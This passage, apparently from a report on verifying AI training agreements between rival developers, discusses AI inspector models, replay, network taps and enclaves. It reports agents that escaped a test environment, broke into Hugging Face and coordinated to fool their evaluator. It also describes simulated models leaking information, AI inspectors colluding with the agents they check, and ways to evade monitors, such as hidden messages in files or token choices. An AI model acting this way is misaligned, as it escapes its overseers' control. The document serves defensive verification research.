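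Training a model from scratch that is good enough to read B's code would be expensive, and neither company would want to contribute its best methods. Fine-tuning an open model on invented inspections with known answers would be cheaper. This would probably improve the model's judgement, but it might not remove any loyalty the original maker had planted.

### A model from a neutral body

A neutral body could keep its model's weights secret from both companies, so neither could use a copy to rehearse for an inspection. But the companies also couldn't examine the model, and a fingerprint would prove only that the body used the same model each time, so they would have to trust the body itself. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and have little power compared with the companies they assess.

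Evaluators are nevertheless gaining access to more of the necessary evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies saved during training). METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training in which a breach of A and B's rule would happen. Goodfire will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and a rival would hesitate to rely on an inspector that also helps to debug the models.

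The market for such bodies is about to grow. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. A company that hires its own auditor can usually also replace it. A and B could avoid this by paying into a common fund and requiring both signatures to appoint or dismiss the body. The body would still need a capable model, and without the money to train one, it would have to borrow one from a developer or start with an open-weights model.

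### A panel of several models

A panel can still work if one member is disloyal. Suppose three models vote on B's compliance, and the panel reports a breach if at least two find one. An honest model catches 70% of breaches and wrongly reports 10% of clean runs, and the models make mistakes independently. The last column applies the earlier single-round formula to each false report rate.

| Panel inspecting B | Breaches caught | False reports | Must catch more than |
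|---|---|---|---|
| One honest model, for comparison | 70% | 10% | 57.5% |
| Three honest models | 78.4% | 2.8% | 52.1% |
| B's model always clears B, the others are honest | 49% | 1% | 50.8% |
| A's model always reports B, the others are honest | 91% | 19% | 64.3% |
| B's model always clears B, A's always reports B, one is honest | 70% | 10% | 57.5% |

If A's and B's models are both completely partisan, their votes cancel out and the honest model decides, so the panel is no worse than the honest model alone. It fails narrowly only when B's model is partisan and A's is fair, so B's model should probably not vote on B. A panel of two neutral models and A's model still works in its worst case, the fourth row.

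The panel must keep the individual votes secret, because A could otherwise read its own model's vote as a message about B's files. A would also have to put its weights on a machine it doesn't control, as in cross-lab monitoring. This may be the hardest condition to accept for a company that guards its weights above everything else.

### Shared blind spots

The table assumes that the models make different mistakes, but B would look for a breach that all three miss. The panel would miss that breach however the votes were counted. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and sometimes from one another's output, so they are likely to share some weaknesses.

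In the 2025 exercise, every model from the two companies except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. A sycophantic inspector might take a comment in B's code as proof that the grader never sees the reasoning.

All the models also occasionally acted as whistleblowers in simulations. In one, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about an order to favour luxury hotels over slums. An inspector with this tendency could leak B's files even if neither company had trained it to. The inspector should therefore have no tool for sending anything except its verdict.

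### Cooperation between the inspector and the inspected

If B's AI agents write its training code and logs, the watchdog is an AI checking the work of other AIs, and they might all cooperate against both developers. Duclaux and colleagues call it collusion when agents coordinate on an outcome that suits their own preferences but defeats the purpose of the arrangement. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual silence is the cooperative outcome.

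Agents can start cooperating without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published its account in August. According to Duclaux and colleagues, this account and OpenAI's own describe agents working together to trick the evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, with no apparent benefit to themselves.

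This is good evidence that agents from one developer can coordinate when they can communicate, but it is weaker evidence about a watchdog, because those agents shared a task and none of them had to inspect the others. A model from another company, reading finished files with no way to reply, would have far less opportunity to collude. But it would be reckless to let a copy of B's model inspect work that B's model had done.

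The agents could still leave messages for the inspector in the files. An ordinary program could remove comments and rename variables before the inspector reads the files, which would destroy many injections and triggers. In the reading test by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner described earlier, the better models understood code altered this way almost as well as the original. The same changes would not work for the instructions B gives to its graders, because the inspector needs to read their wording.

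Duclaux and colleagues also suggest controlling what agents can learn about each other, since greater transparency made cooperation easier in their experiments. A and B should know which models are in the pool, but B's agents don't need to. Even if those agents found out, a random draw would help because they couldn't tell which model would read their work.

### Where the checking can stop

A second AI that inspected the watchdog would raise the same questions about loyalty and rehearsal, and so would a third that inspected the second. A and B can stop adding inspectors well before they are certain, because the inspector only has to be accurate enough to make cheating unprofitable.

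The companies can test this with more invented projects like those they used on the draft plan, mixed with real inspections so that the inspector can't easily tell them apart. If the inspector wrongly reports 10% of clean runs, the break-even rate for catching breaches is 57.5%. At that rate, it would have less than a 4% chance of catching six out of six planted breaches, so catching all six is fairly strong evidence that it does better. To show with similar confidence that its rate of false reports is below 10%, it would have to clear 29 clean projects without a mistake.

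These figures apply only to breaches like the planted ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. A and B would have to keep inventing new breaches, preferably with help from engineers who are paid for each breach the inspector misses.

These tests can't expose a loyalty with a secret trigger, however many are run, because the company that planted it would never use the trigger in a test. A and B have to address that risk when they choose the models. If B needs approval from a majority of the panel and had no part in making any of the models on it, B would have to corrupt at least two models built by others to rig the vote.

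The scaffold is easier to agree on, because both companies can read it in full. The hardware needs separate checks, and buying it from several suppliers could reduce how much the companies have to trust any one of them. A flaw that affects both companies equally would matter less to their rivalry than one that favours B. But they would still want to find it, because if the inspector wrongly cleared both companies, neither could rely on its models' reasoning.

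## Giving the watchdog the evidence it needs

The inspector that A and B choose can judge only the material it receives, and B could show it one training script and run another. Even the script B actually runs can leave out facts that matter, because engineers set many options when they launch a run, and one of those may decide whether a grader receives the chain of thought.

### What the watchdog has to see

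The table lists what B would have to supply, and what the watchdog would miss if it received that item alone.

| Evidence from B | What it shows | What the watchdog would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Where each grader gets its input | Whether B ran this version |
| Reward definitions and grader instructions | What B asks the graders to score | Any extra grader that B left out |
| Logs of grader inputs and scores | What each grader received, by B's account | Entries that B invented or deleted |
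| Checkpoints | How the weights changed during the run | Why they changed |
| Final weights | Which model the run produced | How B trained it |
| Scaffold | How the software separates the reasoning from the answer | What B does with the reasoning afterwards |
| Record of jobs on the cluster | What B's machines were doing, by B's account | Unlisted jobs, and jobs on other machines |

The scaffold, which is easy to overlook, splits the model's output into reasoning and answer during training and sends only the answer to the grader. If it splits the output in the wrong place on some tasks, the grader receives part of the reasoning even though nothing is wrong with the grader's instructions.

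The items are stronger evidence together, because a false log has to agree with the grader's instructions, the checkpoints and the job record. But B holds all of these files and, with enough work, could fabricate a consistent set.

### Fingerprints in advance

In the inspection plan, B gives A the fingerprints of its files when the run ends. Giving them earlier would leave B less time to rewrite anything. B could give A fingerprints of its code and settings before the first training step, and of its logs and checkpoints every hour after that. If each fingerprint also covers the one before it, B can't quietly drop an hour from the sequence. A 60-day run would produce 1,440 hourly fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or about 46 kilobytes.

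Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a similar rule as one example of what states might agree to. Developers would commit every checkpoint, and the training data used between checkpoints, to an independent body without revealing them.

B could still commit to clean code and run something else. With hourly fingerprints, it would have to write the false log during the real run, before it knew which parts the watchdog would check. That is harder than altering the files afterwards, but a determined cheater could automate it.

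### Certificates signed by the chip

Hardware attestation connects the files to a machine. For a training run, it could work like this:

1. When the machine starts, the chip checks that it is loading only approved system software.
2. Before the job begins, the chip computes fingerprints of the training code, the settings and the starting weights.
3. When the job ends, it computes a fingerprint of the new weights.
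4. It signs all the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
5. The watchdog checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the files that B supplied.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that security features in chips could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips are doing. They add that this still requires a way to establish which code and data a job really uses when its owner is trying to hide them. Chipmakers would then have to adopt the new designs, and owners might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure.

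Cankaya would rather not rely on such chips, at least between hostile states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the visible layout intact. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A and B are in a better position, since they may both buy from Nvidia and have no reason to think it favours either. But B keeps the machines in its own building, where it has plenty of time to attack them.

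A valid certificate can also fail to reveal the breach. The certified code might send the model's output across the network to a grader on an ordinary machine. The chip would correctly certify the code it ran, but the certificate would give the watchdog no information about the grader.

### Repeating part of the run

Replay doesn't require trusting B's chips. Once B has committed to its records, A picks some at random, and the watchdog repeats the computations on machines A has reason to trust. The watchdog could repeat three parts of each reinforcement learning step.

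| Part of the step | Recorded inputs | Output to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts a task | Checkpoint, task, random seed | Reasoning and answer |
| A grader scores the attempt | Grader's weights, instructions, text received | Score |
| B updates the model | Old weights, attempts, scores | New weights |

The watchdog needs all three. Suppose B runs a clean grader and logs its scores, but also runs a secret grader on the reasoning and trains on the secret scores. The attempts and the logged scores would replay perfectly. The watchdog could detect the secret grader only by replaying the update, because the logged scores would not produce the new weights.

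### Why the numbers don't match

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 100 and 0.4, rounds the result to 100, adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A graphics chip splits each long sum among many small units and then combines their results. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that, for models that turn text into lists of numbers, changing the batch size on a graphics chip moved the results by about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. With one compressed 8-bit format, the other inputs in the batch could move a result by as much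 as 0.03.

Such small rounding differences can change which token a language model picks when two have nearly equal scores, and all the text after that token may then change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different outputs.

If A treated every mismatch as cheating, it would constantly accuse an honest B, but ignoring mismatches would let B pass off any cheating as rounding error. Researchers have tried both removing the differences and measuring how large they can get when B is honest.

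### Matching every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this apparent randomness is only missing information. The work covers inference, which means running a finished model as opposed to training it. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
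- the way the job was divided among several chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so B would have to log one extra number per pass. Two chips of the same model gave identical results, and changing the contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exceptions came from a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. In Cankaya's tests, these routines appeared only in software that unpacks weights stored as small integers.

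The watchdog wouldn't need the same chips as B. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on one block of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. Checking 3,200 requests a day on a much larger model would take about three high-end server processors for the arithmetic alone, and Cankaya expects imitating the rounding to require at least ten times as many. The program doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, although most of the mixture-of-experts models Cankaya tested gave identical results on repeated runs.

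Exact replay can expose unreported requests through rounding errors. If B slips an unreported request into a batch, the batch size changes, and the rounding of the other results often changes too. B could prevent this by using software whose results don't depend on batch size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software and claims that it is only slightly slower. A and B might therefore have to ban this kind of software in the inspected system, even though it makes replay simpler.

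### Measuring the mismatch

Karvonen and colleagues accept that the numbers will differ slightly and ask whether a difference is too large to be rounding. Language models choose tokens partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If B records the seed, the watchdog can generate the same random numbers. It then works as follows:

1. The watchdog feeds B's recorded text through the model in a single pass, which is faster than writing the text again.
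2. At each position, it adds the random numbers to the model's scores and finds the token that should have won.
3. If B's token is different, it measures how far that token fell short of the winner.
4. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

For example, if the winning token scored 8.31 and B's token scored 8.30, rounding could explain the difference. A gap of 2 would be much more suspicious. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

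One test used models whose weights had been cut to 4 bits each, which a company might do secretly to save money. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished these from unaltered models almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). If B also records a compressed sample of the model's intermediate numbers, two tokens are enough. That would help in checking graders, whose whole output may be a single score.

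The method works less well when honest machines differ. For the largest model tested, with 30 billion weights, the standard version could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest runs came from two kinds of chip. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the watchdog used the same setup as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues also write that TOPLOC, the 258-byte record described earlier, misses small changes such as reduced precision because it applies one threshold to every model. TOPLOC's own developers reported better results.

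Another weakness of recording intermediate numbers is that the records show only that the model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it. B could write a harmless chain of thought by hand, run the model over it and record genuine numbers. The seed-based test detects this, because a handwritten text would rarely contain the tokens that the seed would have selected.

For A and B's rule, the statistical method is probably good enough to check the logged graders, because adding a chain of thought to a grader's input should change its calculations far more than rounding does.

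### The missing piece is training

These results are all for inference, so they cover the attempts and the scores but not the update. Training uses more of the routines that add numbers in order of arrival than inference does. Cankaya found them in widely used code for the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight. Routines that add in a fixed order exist, and DeepSeek's report on its V4 models describes using them in large-scale training.

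A looser comparison might work for a single update, since different scores should usually push the weights in a noticeably different direction. But B could mix a little of the secret score into each step, small enough to pass as rounding, and the effect would add up over thousands of steps. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay is an open problem. So the watchdog is currently weakest at checking the update, the only part of the step that would expose a secret grader.

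### Training that nobody declared

Even if the watchdog could replay everything B showed it, B might still have trained on the chain of thought in a job it never mentioned. Baker and colleagues split this problem into two tasks: accounting for all the work done in known data centres, and making sure nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A and B can reduce the problem by choosing a narrower rule, such as one that covers only models B offers to customers. The watchdog could trace such a model from its released weights back through its checkpoints to random starting weights or to a model that has already passed. A secret training run elsewhere could then affect the released model only through distillation or some other input. The watchdog would have to trace those inputs, but it wouldn't have to watch every computer B owns.

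This doesn't work if the rule covers models that B keeps for its own use. B could train one in secret, use it for research and never release it. To rule that out, A needs evidence about machines and buildings as well as files.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya's working paper proposes to capture the evidence continuously and inspect samples of it later. It starts with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Taps are already common outside AI. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 such devices in Frankfurt to record and timestamp trading traffic. In Cankaya's design, the taps sit on every cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world:

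1. The tap divides the traffic into small groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. It does not interpret the contents.
2. It sends only the hashes to A, through an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives B a copy of the same light, so B can confirm that nothing else left the building.
3. Both companies record when each hash arrived. The tap doesn't send the time itself, because its last digits could carry a hidden message.
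4. B stores the original traffic and writes a manifest, which is a list of what the traffic was. One entry might say that the hashes from one moment to another belong to the answer to a certain customer request.
5. Later, A picks some hashes, and B has to produce the matching traffic in an isolated room. If B has lost it, or if it doesn't match, B fails the check.

B can lie in the manifest, but the watchdog will compare each sampled entry with the traffic and repeat the computation that supposedly produced it. Ideally, replay would account for everything that leaves the servers. Cankaya doesn't know how close a real data centre could come to this, because much of its traffic is file transfers and administration.

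The scheme detects hidden work by its results. B could run a secret job inside the monitored servers, but a model is of little use until its weights or answers get out, so B would try to hide them in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent this. The gateway overwrites the unused parts of each packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the unused parts nor the timing can carry a message. Some fields have to be random for security. For those, each company commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

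The model's own answers remain the largest leak. Wherever rounding leaves two tokens plausible, B can choose between them to send a bit of secret data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used statistical replay to limit this. On a 30-billion-weight model, B could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity for secret data without being detected. If a data centre sent out enough data to smuggle out a model's weights in about a day, replay would increase the time needed to more than 200 days.

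A bigger data centre sends more text, so it leaks faster. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it shows why exact replay would be valuable here even if a statistical check is enough for graders. By comparison, B could send only about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at a normal rate.

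Training is harder to record than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests on its own, so a tap at its edge captures everything of interest. A large training run may occupy a whole cluster, with enormous amounts of data passing between chips. The taps would have to surround the cluster or record random samples of its internal traffic, and engineers are still testing whether sampling is practical. Guards and sensors also have to make sure no data leaves by another route, such as a radio transmitter or a signal on the power line.

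### Testing what is in memory

A memory challenge is a timed question about the data a machine holds. B claims that a certain model is in a server's memory, A asks for the data at a random position, and a device next to the server times the answer. Reading from the server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, so a slow answer suggests that the data is somewhere else.

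The same test can show that a machine holds nothing else. A fills all of the machine's memory with random data, which B can't compress, and then asks for random pieces of that data. If B had kept a hidden model there, some of the data would not have fit. For a group of servers, Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory would take tens of minutes and filling the disks would take hours. The developers could do this between jobs, so that no secret model survives from one to the next.

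Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps. Early experiments on wiping memory are under way, but to Cankaya's knowledge nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

### Six layers for finding hidden work

Baker and colleagues suggest six kinds of evidence, independent enough that a cheater would have to defeat each one separately. Their proposal is meant for states and for large operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

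| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of what they run | Inspectors may not trust the suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips doesn't fit the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | The declared jobs account for too little of the power used | Estimating how much power a job should use |
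| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a hidden job or site | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Their accounts contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Others can't easily check the findings |

Power meters are an example of why several layers are useful. Suppose B's declared jobs account for only 80% of the work that its power use implies. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, the other 20% would be equivalent to 2,000 chips working in secret. But B could reply that its code is inefficient, and to judge that reply, A would need a good estimate of how efficient the code should be.

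Taps and meters help only at sites the inspectors know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting chips by their unique identifiers, which could reveal missing ones, and comparing a site's power use with its declared chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes permanent on-site inspectors, and seals like those nuclear inspectors use to detect whether anyone has moved material. Baker and colleagues would rely on staff and intelligence agencies to find a hidden building, with satellite images as a supplement.

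A and B have no intelligence agencies, and B can rent computers from a cloud company without building anything. The forbidden training could also be small, since a short round of fine-tuning takes far less computing than thousands of chips running for months. So A would probably depend on B's staff and cloud companies' records. This is a strong reason to prefer the narrower rule for released models, because the watchdog can work backwards from their weights.

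### How soon any of this could exist

Developers could start making hourly fingerprints now, because the software is standard. Karvonen and colleagues have released code for statistical replay that works with a popular program for running models. Cankaya's exact replay is a slower proof of concept.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months, spending less on parts than on salaries. Nobody had built one when they published the design. They want the full system to be ready for installation within weeks or months of states deciding they need it, so the design avoids new chips, which take years to develop and deliver. That timeline is a goal, and several of the parts still need research.

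Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. They expect that a determined cheater could get around the layers based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. A and B could therefore begin with fingerprints, statistical replay and protection for whistleblowers, but these measures would leave the update and any secret cluster largely unchecked.

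### When a certificate goes out of date

On Monday the watchdog certifies B's model. On Tuesday B fine-tunes it against the chain of thought and gives customers the new version. Monday's certificate is still accurate, but it describes a model that B no longer uses.

Each certificate should therefore include the fingerprint of the weights, the version of the rule and the period it covers. Any change to the weights would require a new certificate. Renewal can take much less work than the first inspection, because the watchdog only has to examine the training since the last certified checkpoint. It also has to confirm that B is using the certified weights, for example by replaying a random sample of B's answers to customers.

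If A inspects on the first of every month, B can switch to a forbidden model on the second and switch back on the last day. Surprise inspections make this riskier. Continuous capture works even better, because the watchdog can look at any day since the previous inspection. But B has to store its traffic for as long as the agreement requires, and the taps must never stop. B would have to explain any gap in the hashes, even if it had done nothing wrong during that time.

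The same approach works for the scaffold. B can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by giving it new prompts or tools, so a certificate about behaviour would have to cover the scaffold too. This is less pressing for A and B because their rule concerns training.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

If A and B are AI agents, a certificate could be out of date within seconds, because an agent might pass an inspection, then change its own code and break the agreement. The theory of program equilibrium avoids this problem by assuming that each program acts exactly as submitted.

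The agents could ask for a new attestation before every exchange. Each would send the other a fresh random number and require it in the signed reply, so that neither could reuse an old signature. This would show what code is running at that moment. That is enough for a trade that both sides complete at once, but a promise about next year needs assurance that lasts until then.

To make a lasting promise, each agent could run on a machine that rejects any new version of its code unless a jointly built watchdog approves it. The agent could still learn and improve, as long as every update keeps the promise. The watchdog would have to judge what the new code will do, and by Rice's theorem no method can do this correctly for every program. The watchdog could reject any update whose behavior it can't determine, which would be safe but might block many harmless improvements.

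The definition of the agent also has to be clear. Two agents with the same weights may act differently because they remember different things, so the fingerprint has to include memory. An agent could also keep its own code unchanged but hand its money to a new agent that never made the promise, so the promise has to bind successors. Freeman's method, in which the agent moves into a machine built under observation, establishes which code that machine starts with. The other side must still make sure that the machine can't change that code later and that no free copy of the old agent is running elsewhere. Filling the old machine's memory with random data could remove a copy there, but it wouldn't detect copies on machines the agent never declared.

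## Sealing the inspection

The watchdog can now receive B's code, logs and checkpoints, but B won't hand them over unless it is sure that nothing except the verdict will get out. A won't rely on the verdict unless it is sure that B couldn't alter the watchdog or its answer. An ordinary computer can't meet both conditions, because its owner can read and change whatever is on it. B could change the verdict if the inspection ran on B's computer, and A could read B's secrets if it ran on A's. The companies could instead use a chip that locks out its owner, a set of computers that check one another, or a mathematical proof that needs no shared computer.

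### Inside an enclave

An inspection of B inside an enclave could work like this:

1. A and B agree on the watchdog's weights and scaffold, and each computes the fingerprints.
2. A machine loads the watchdog into an enclave. The hardware takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it starts, from the firmware up.
3. The watchdog creates two matching keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
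4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprints and the public key. A and B both check it.
5. B encrypts its files with the public key and sends them in.
6. The watchdog reads the files, signs its verdict and shuts down, which destroys the private key and everything it has read.

If someone swaps in a different watchdog, the fingerprints in step 4 will be wrong, so B will withhold its files and A will ignore the verdict. Because a long inspection might have to survive a restart, the hardware can seal the private key, which means storing it on disk so that only the same program on the same chip can unlock it.

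Restarts also give B a way to cheat. Suppose the watchdog catches a breach 70% of the time and its answers vary from run to run. If B runs the inspection five times and sends A only the best result, the chance of at least one favourable verdict is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A can prevent this by making the watchdog wait for A's permission before it reads anything. Each permission would work only with the key from one start, so B would need a new permission from A for every attempt.

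### The OpenMined trial

The demonstration that Harack cites in support of machine inspectors took place in 2024 and used an enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* how OpenMined ran it with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its private models, and the institute used five rows from a public set of biology questions instead of a confidential test. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 graphics chip.

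Each side first published a fake version of its material in the same format as the real one. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the fakes and submitted it with rules for what could go in, what could come out and when it could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then loaded the real model and questions, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

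The design hid only some things from each side, as Beers and Toner (2025) also explain in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

| Item | Could Anthropic see it? | Could the institute see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Model architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Biology questions | No | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Yes | Yes |

Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. (Beers and Toner say only that the run took under two hours.) Trask and colleagues report that the enclave itself slows a graphics chip by less than 5%. A and B would take much longer to agree, because their lawyers would argue over every line of the plan.

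OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. The evaluators used unpublished prompts and never saw the model's weights, while Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined says the 2024 trial did not have this two-way secrecy because its model and questions were public.

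The later trial is good evidence that a large AI company's lawyers and security staff will accept an enclave for a commercial model. But neither evaluator was Google's rival, and Google supplied the cloud. A would want to know how well an enclave resists attacks by the data centre's owner before relying on one in B's data centre.

### Attacks on enclaves

Enclaves have a long history of leaks. Trask and colleagues list older attacks that read secrets from traces left in the processor, disturbed the chip to cause errors an attacker could exploit, or measured its timing or power use. They argue that finding and fixing these flaws made enclaves on ordinary processors more trustworthy. Enclaves on graphics chips were still in public testing at the time of the 2024 trial. Large models need many such chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model.

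Attacks published in 2025 were more worrying for A and B. Academic researchers placed cheap devices between the processor and the memory of servers with Intel and AMD chips. The data in memory was encrypted, but the same data at the same address always looked the same after encryption. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys, in some cases the keys that sign attestations. In 2026, researchers published a flaw that let a machine's operator interfere with an enclave using software alone. A software update can fix such a flaw, but it can't stop someone from attaching a device to the memory.

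With a stolen signing key, B could attest that the agreed watchdog was running in an enclave when it was running on an ordinary machine, and then change the verdict to yes. A would see a valid signature and the right fingerprints. Chipmakers usually don't promise protection against people who can open the machine, and B could open any machine in its own building.

A and B could put the enclave in a neutral data centre, with guards they both approve. They would then have to trust the chipmaker, the guards and whoever runs the service that checks attestations (Microsoft and Nvidia in the 2024 trial). Two companies that already rent computers from the same cloud provider might accept that. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group that studies how to verify AI agreements, considers enclaves usable today at limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. It thinks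 a scalable system for extremely sensitive computations may take a few years of intense effort.

### Computers that check one another

Cankaya's working paper for MIRI is about rival states, which can't assume that any manufacturer is neutral. It proposes an isolated room in the inspected side's data centre with at least three small groups of computers. The inspected side trusts one group, the relying side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The hardware and software of each group come from different suppliers. If A and B used this design to inspect B, it would work as follows:

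1. A sends in its request, such as which records to examine, through a one-way optical fibre. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser.
2. B supplies the records. A splitter, made of glass fibres fused together, gives all three groups the same copy.
3. Each group checks the records against the fingerprints, repeats the computation and judges whether B kept the rule.
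4. The groups compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
5. The verdict passes through a relay that B controls. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which removes anything hidden in the original beam. It also sends the verdict at a time that A's computer can't choose.
6. Another splitter returns a copy of the relayed verdict to A's computer in the room, which confirms that B's relay didn't change it.

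In this design, neither A nor B has to trust the other's computers. Both have to trust the walls, the guards, and the optical parts such as the splitters, which contain no software and are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

Running a large model takes fast, complicated hardware that even its owner can't fully secure. Cankaya would therefore have each side use a small, simple computer to supervise a faster one. To check a grader's score, the small computer sends the fast one the grader's weights and input text, but not the score B recorded. It then compares B's score with the one the fast computer returns. Because B's score is withheld, a compromised fast computer couldn't simply copy it.

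The comparison in step 4 gives both companies a veto. If the watchdog finds a breach, B could block the verdict by having its computer report something different. But a mismatch starts an investigation, so B would avoid the bad verdict only to come under suspicion. An investigation also starts if the repeated computation gives a different result, and investigators then have to find out whether B lied or something broke.

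The three groups protect against tampered computers but not against a watchdog with poor judgement. If all three run the same model, a comment in B's code that fools one copy will probably fool the others. If they run different models, honest disagreements will often block the verdict. A and B could instead run the whole panel of models on each group and compare only the panel's final answer. Each group would have to round in the same way, because a tiny difference could change a close decision.

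Nobody has yet built the complete room. Cankaya lists unsolved problems, including how to power it without opening a route for leaks and how to install each side's computers securely. Each data centre could have its own room, so that B's secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Fewer, shared rooms would be easier to guard, but B would have to send its files to them.

### Why Cankaya rejects a chip that both sides trust

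A single trusted chip would be much simpler than three groups of computers, and others are trying to design one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. The second processor would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip and could sign statements about it, for example that a training run stayed below a limit. Any attempt to open the case would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip. The whole design would be public so that every country could examine it.

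Publishing the design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Cankaya's main objection, described earlier, is that nobody can prove a chip is free of hidden sabotage. Even a perfect processor would need other electronics, and the part that converts light from a fibre into bits contains a sophisticated processor of its own. Making such parts so that one country can trust them takes years and expensive factories, and making them so that two hostile countries can is harder still. Cankaya therefore wants researchers to give hardware that both sides trust much lower priority and let each side bring a computer it already trusts.

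Petrie and colleagues accept that several technical problems remain and that early versions may be less secure, but they are confident that some version is feasible. Unlike an isolated room, their chip could also block a forbidden computation before it ran. Cankaya's argument is stronger for an agreement in the next few years, because the room can use existing hardware. In the long run, chips that enforce the rules might be cheaper than guarding a room in every data centre.

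### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. A warhead's radiation can show that it is genuine, but detailed measurements could also reveal how it works. Engineers therefore designed information barriers, which are sealed systems that take the measurements, analyse them and show the inspector only the conclusion.

Cankaya describes two of them as precedents. CIVET analysed readings from a radiation detector and gave the inspectors only a go or no-go result. It ran software that both sides had developed together, on simple hardware that both could inspect fully. TRIS was built for one operation, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum, and used custom hardware in an isolated environment.

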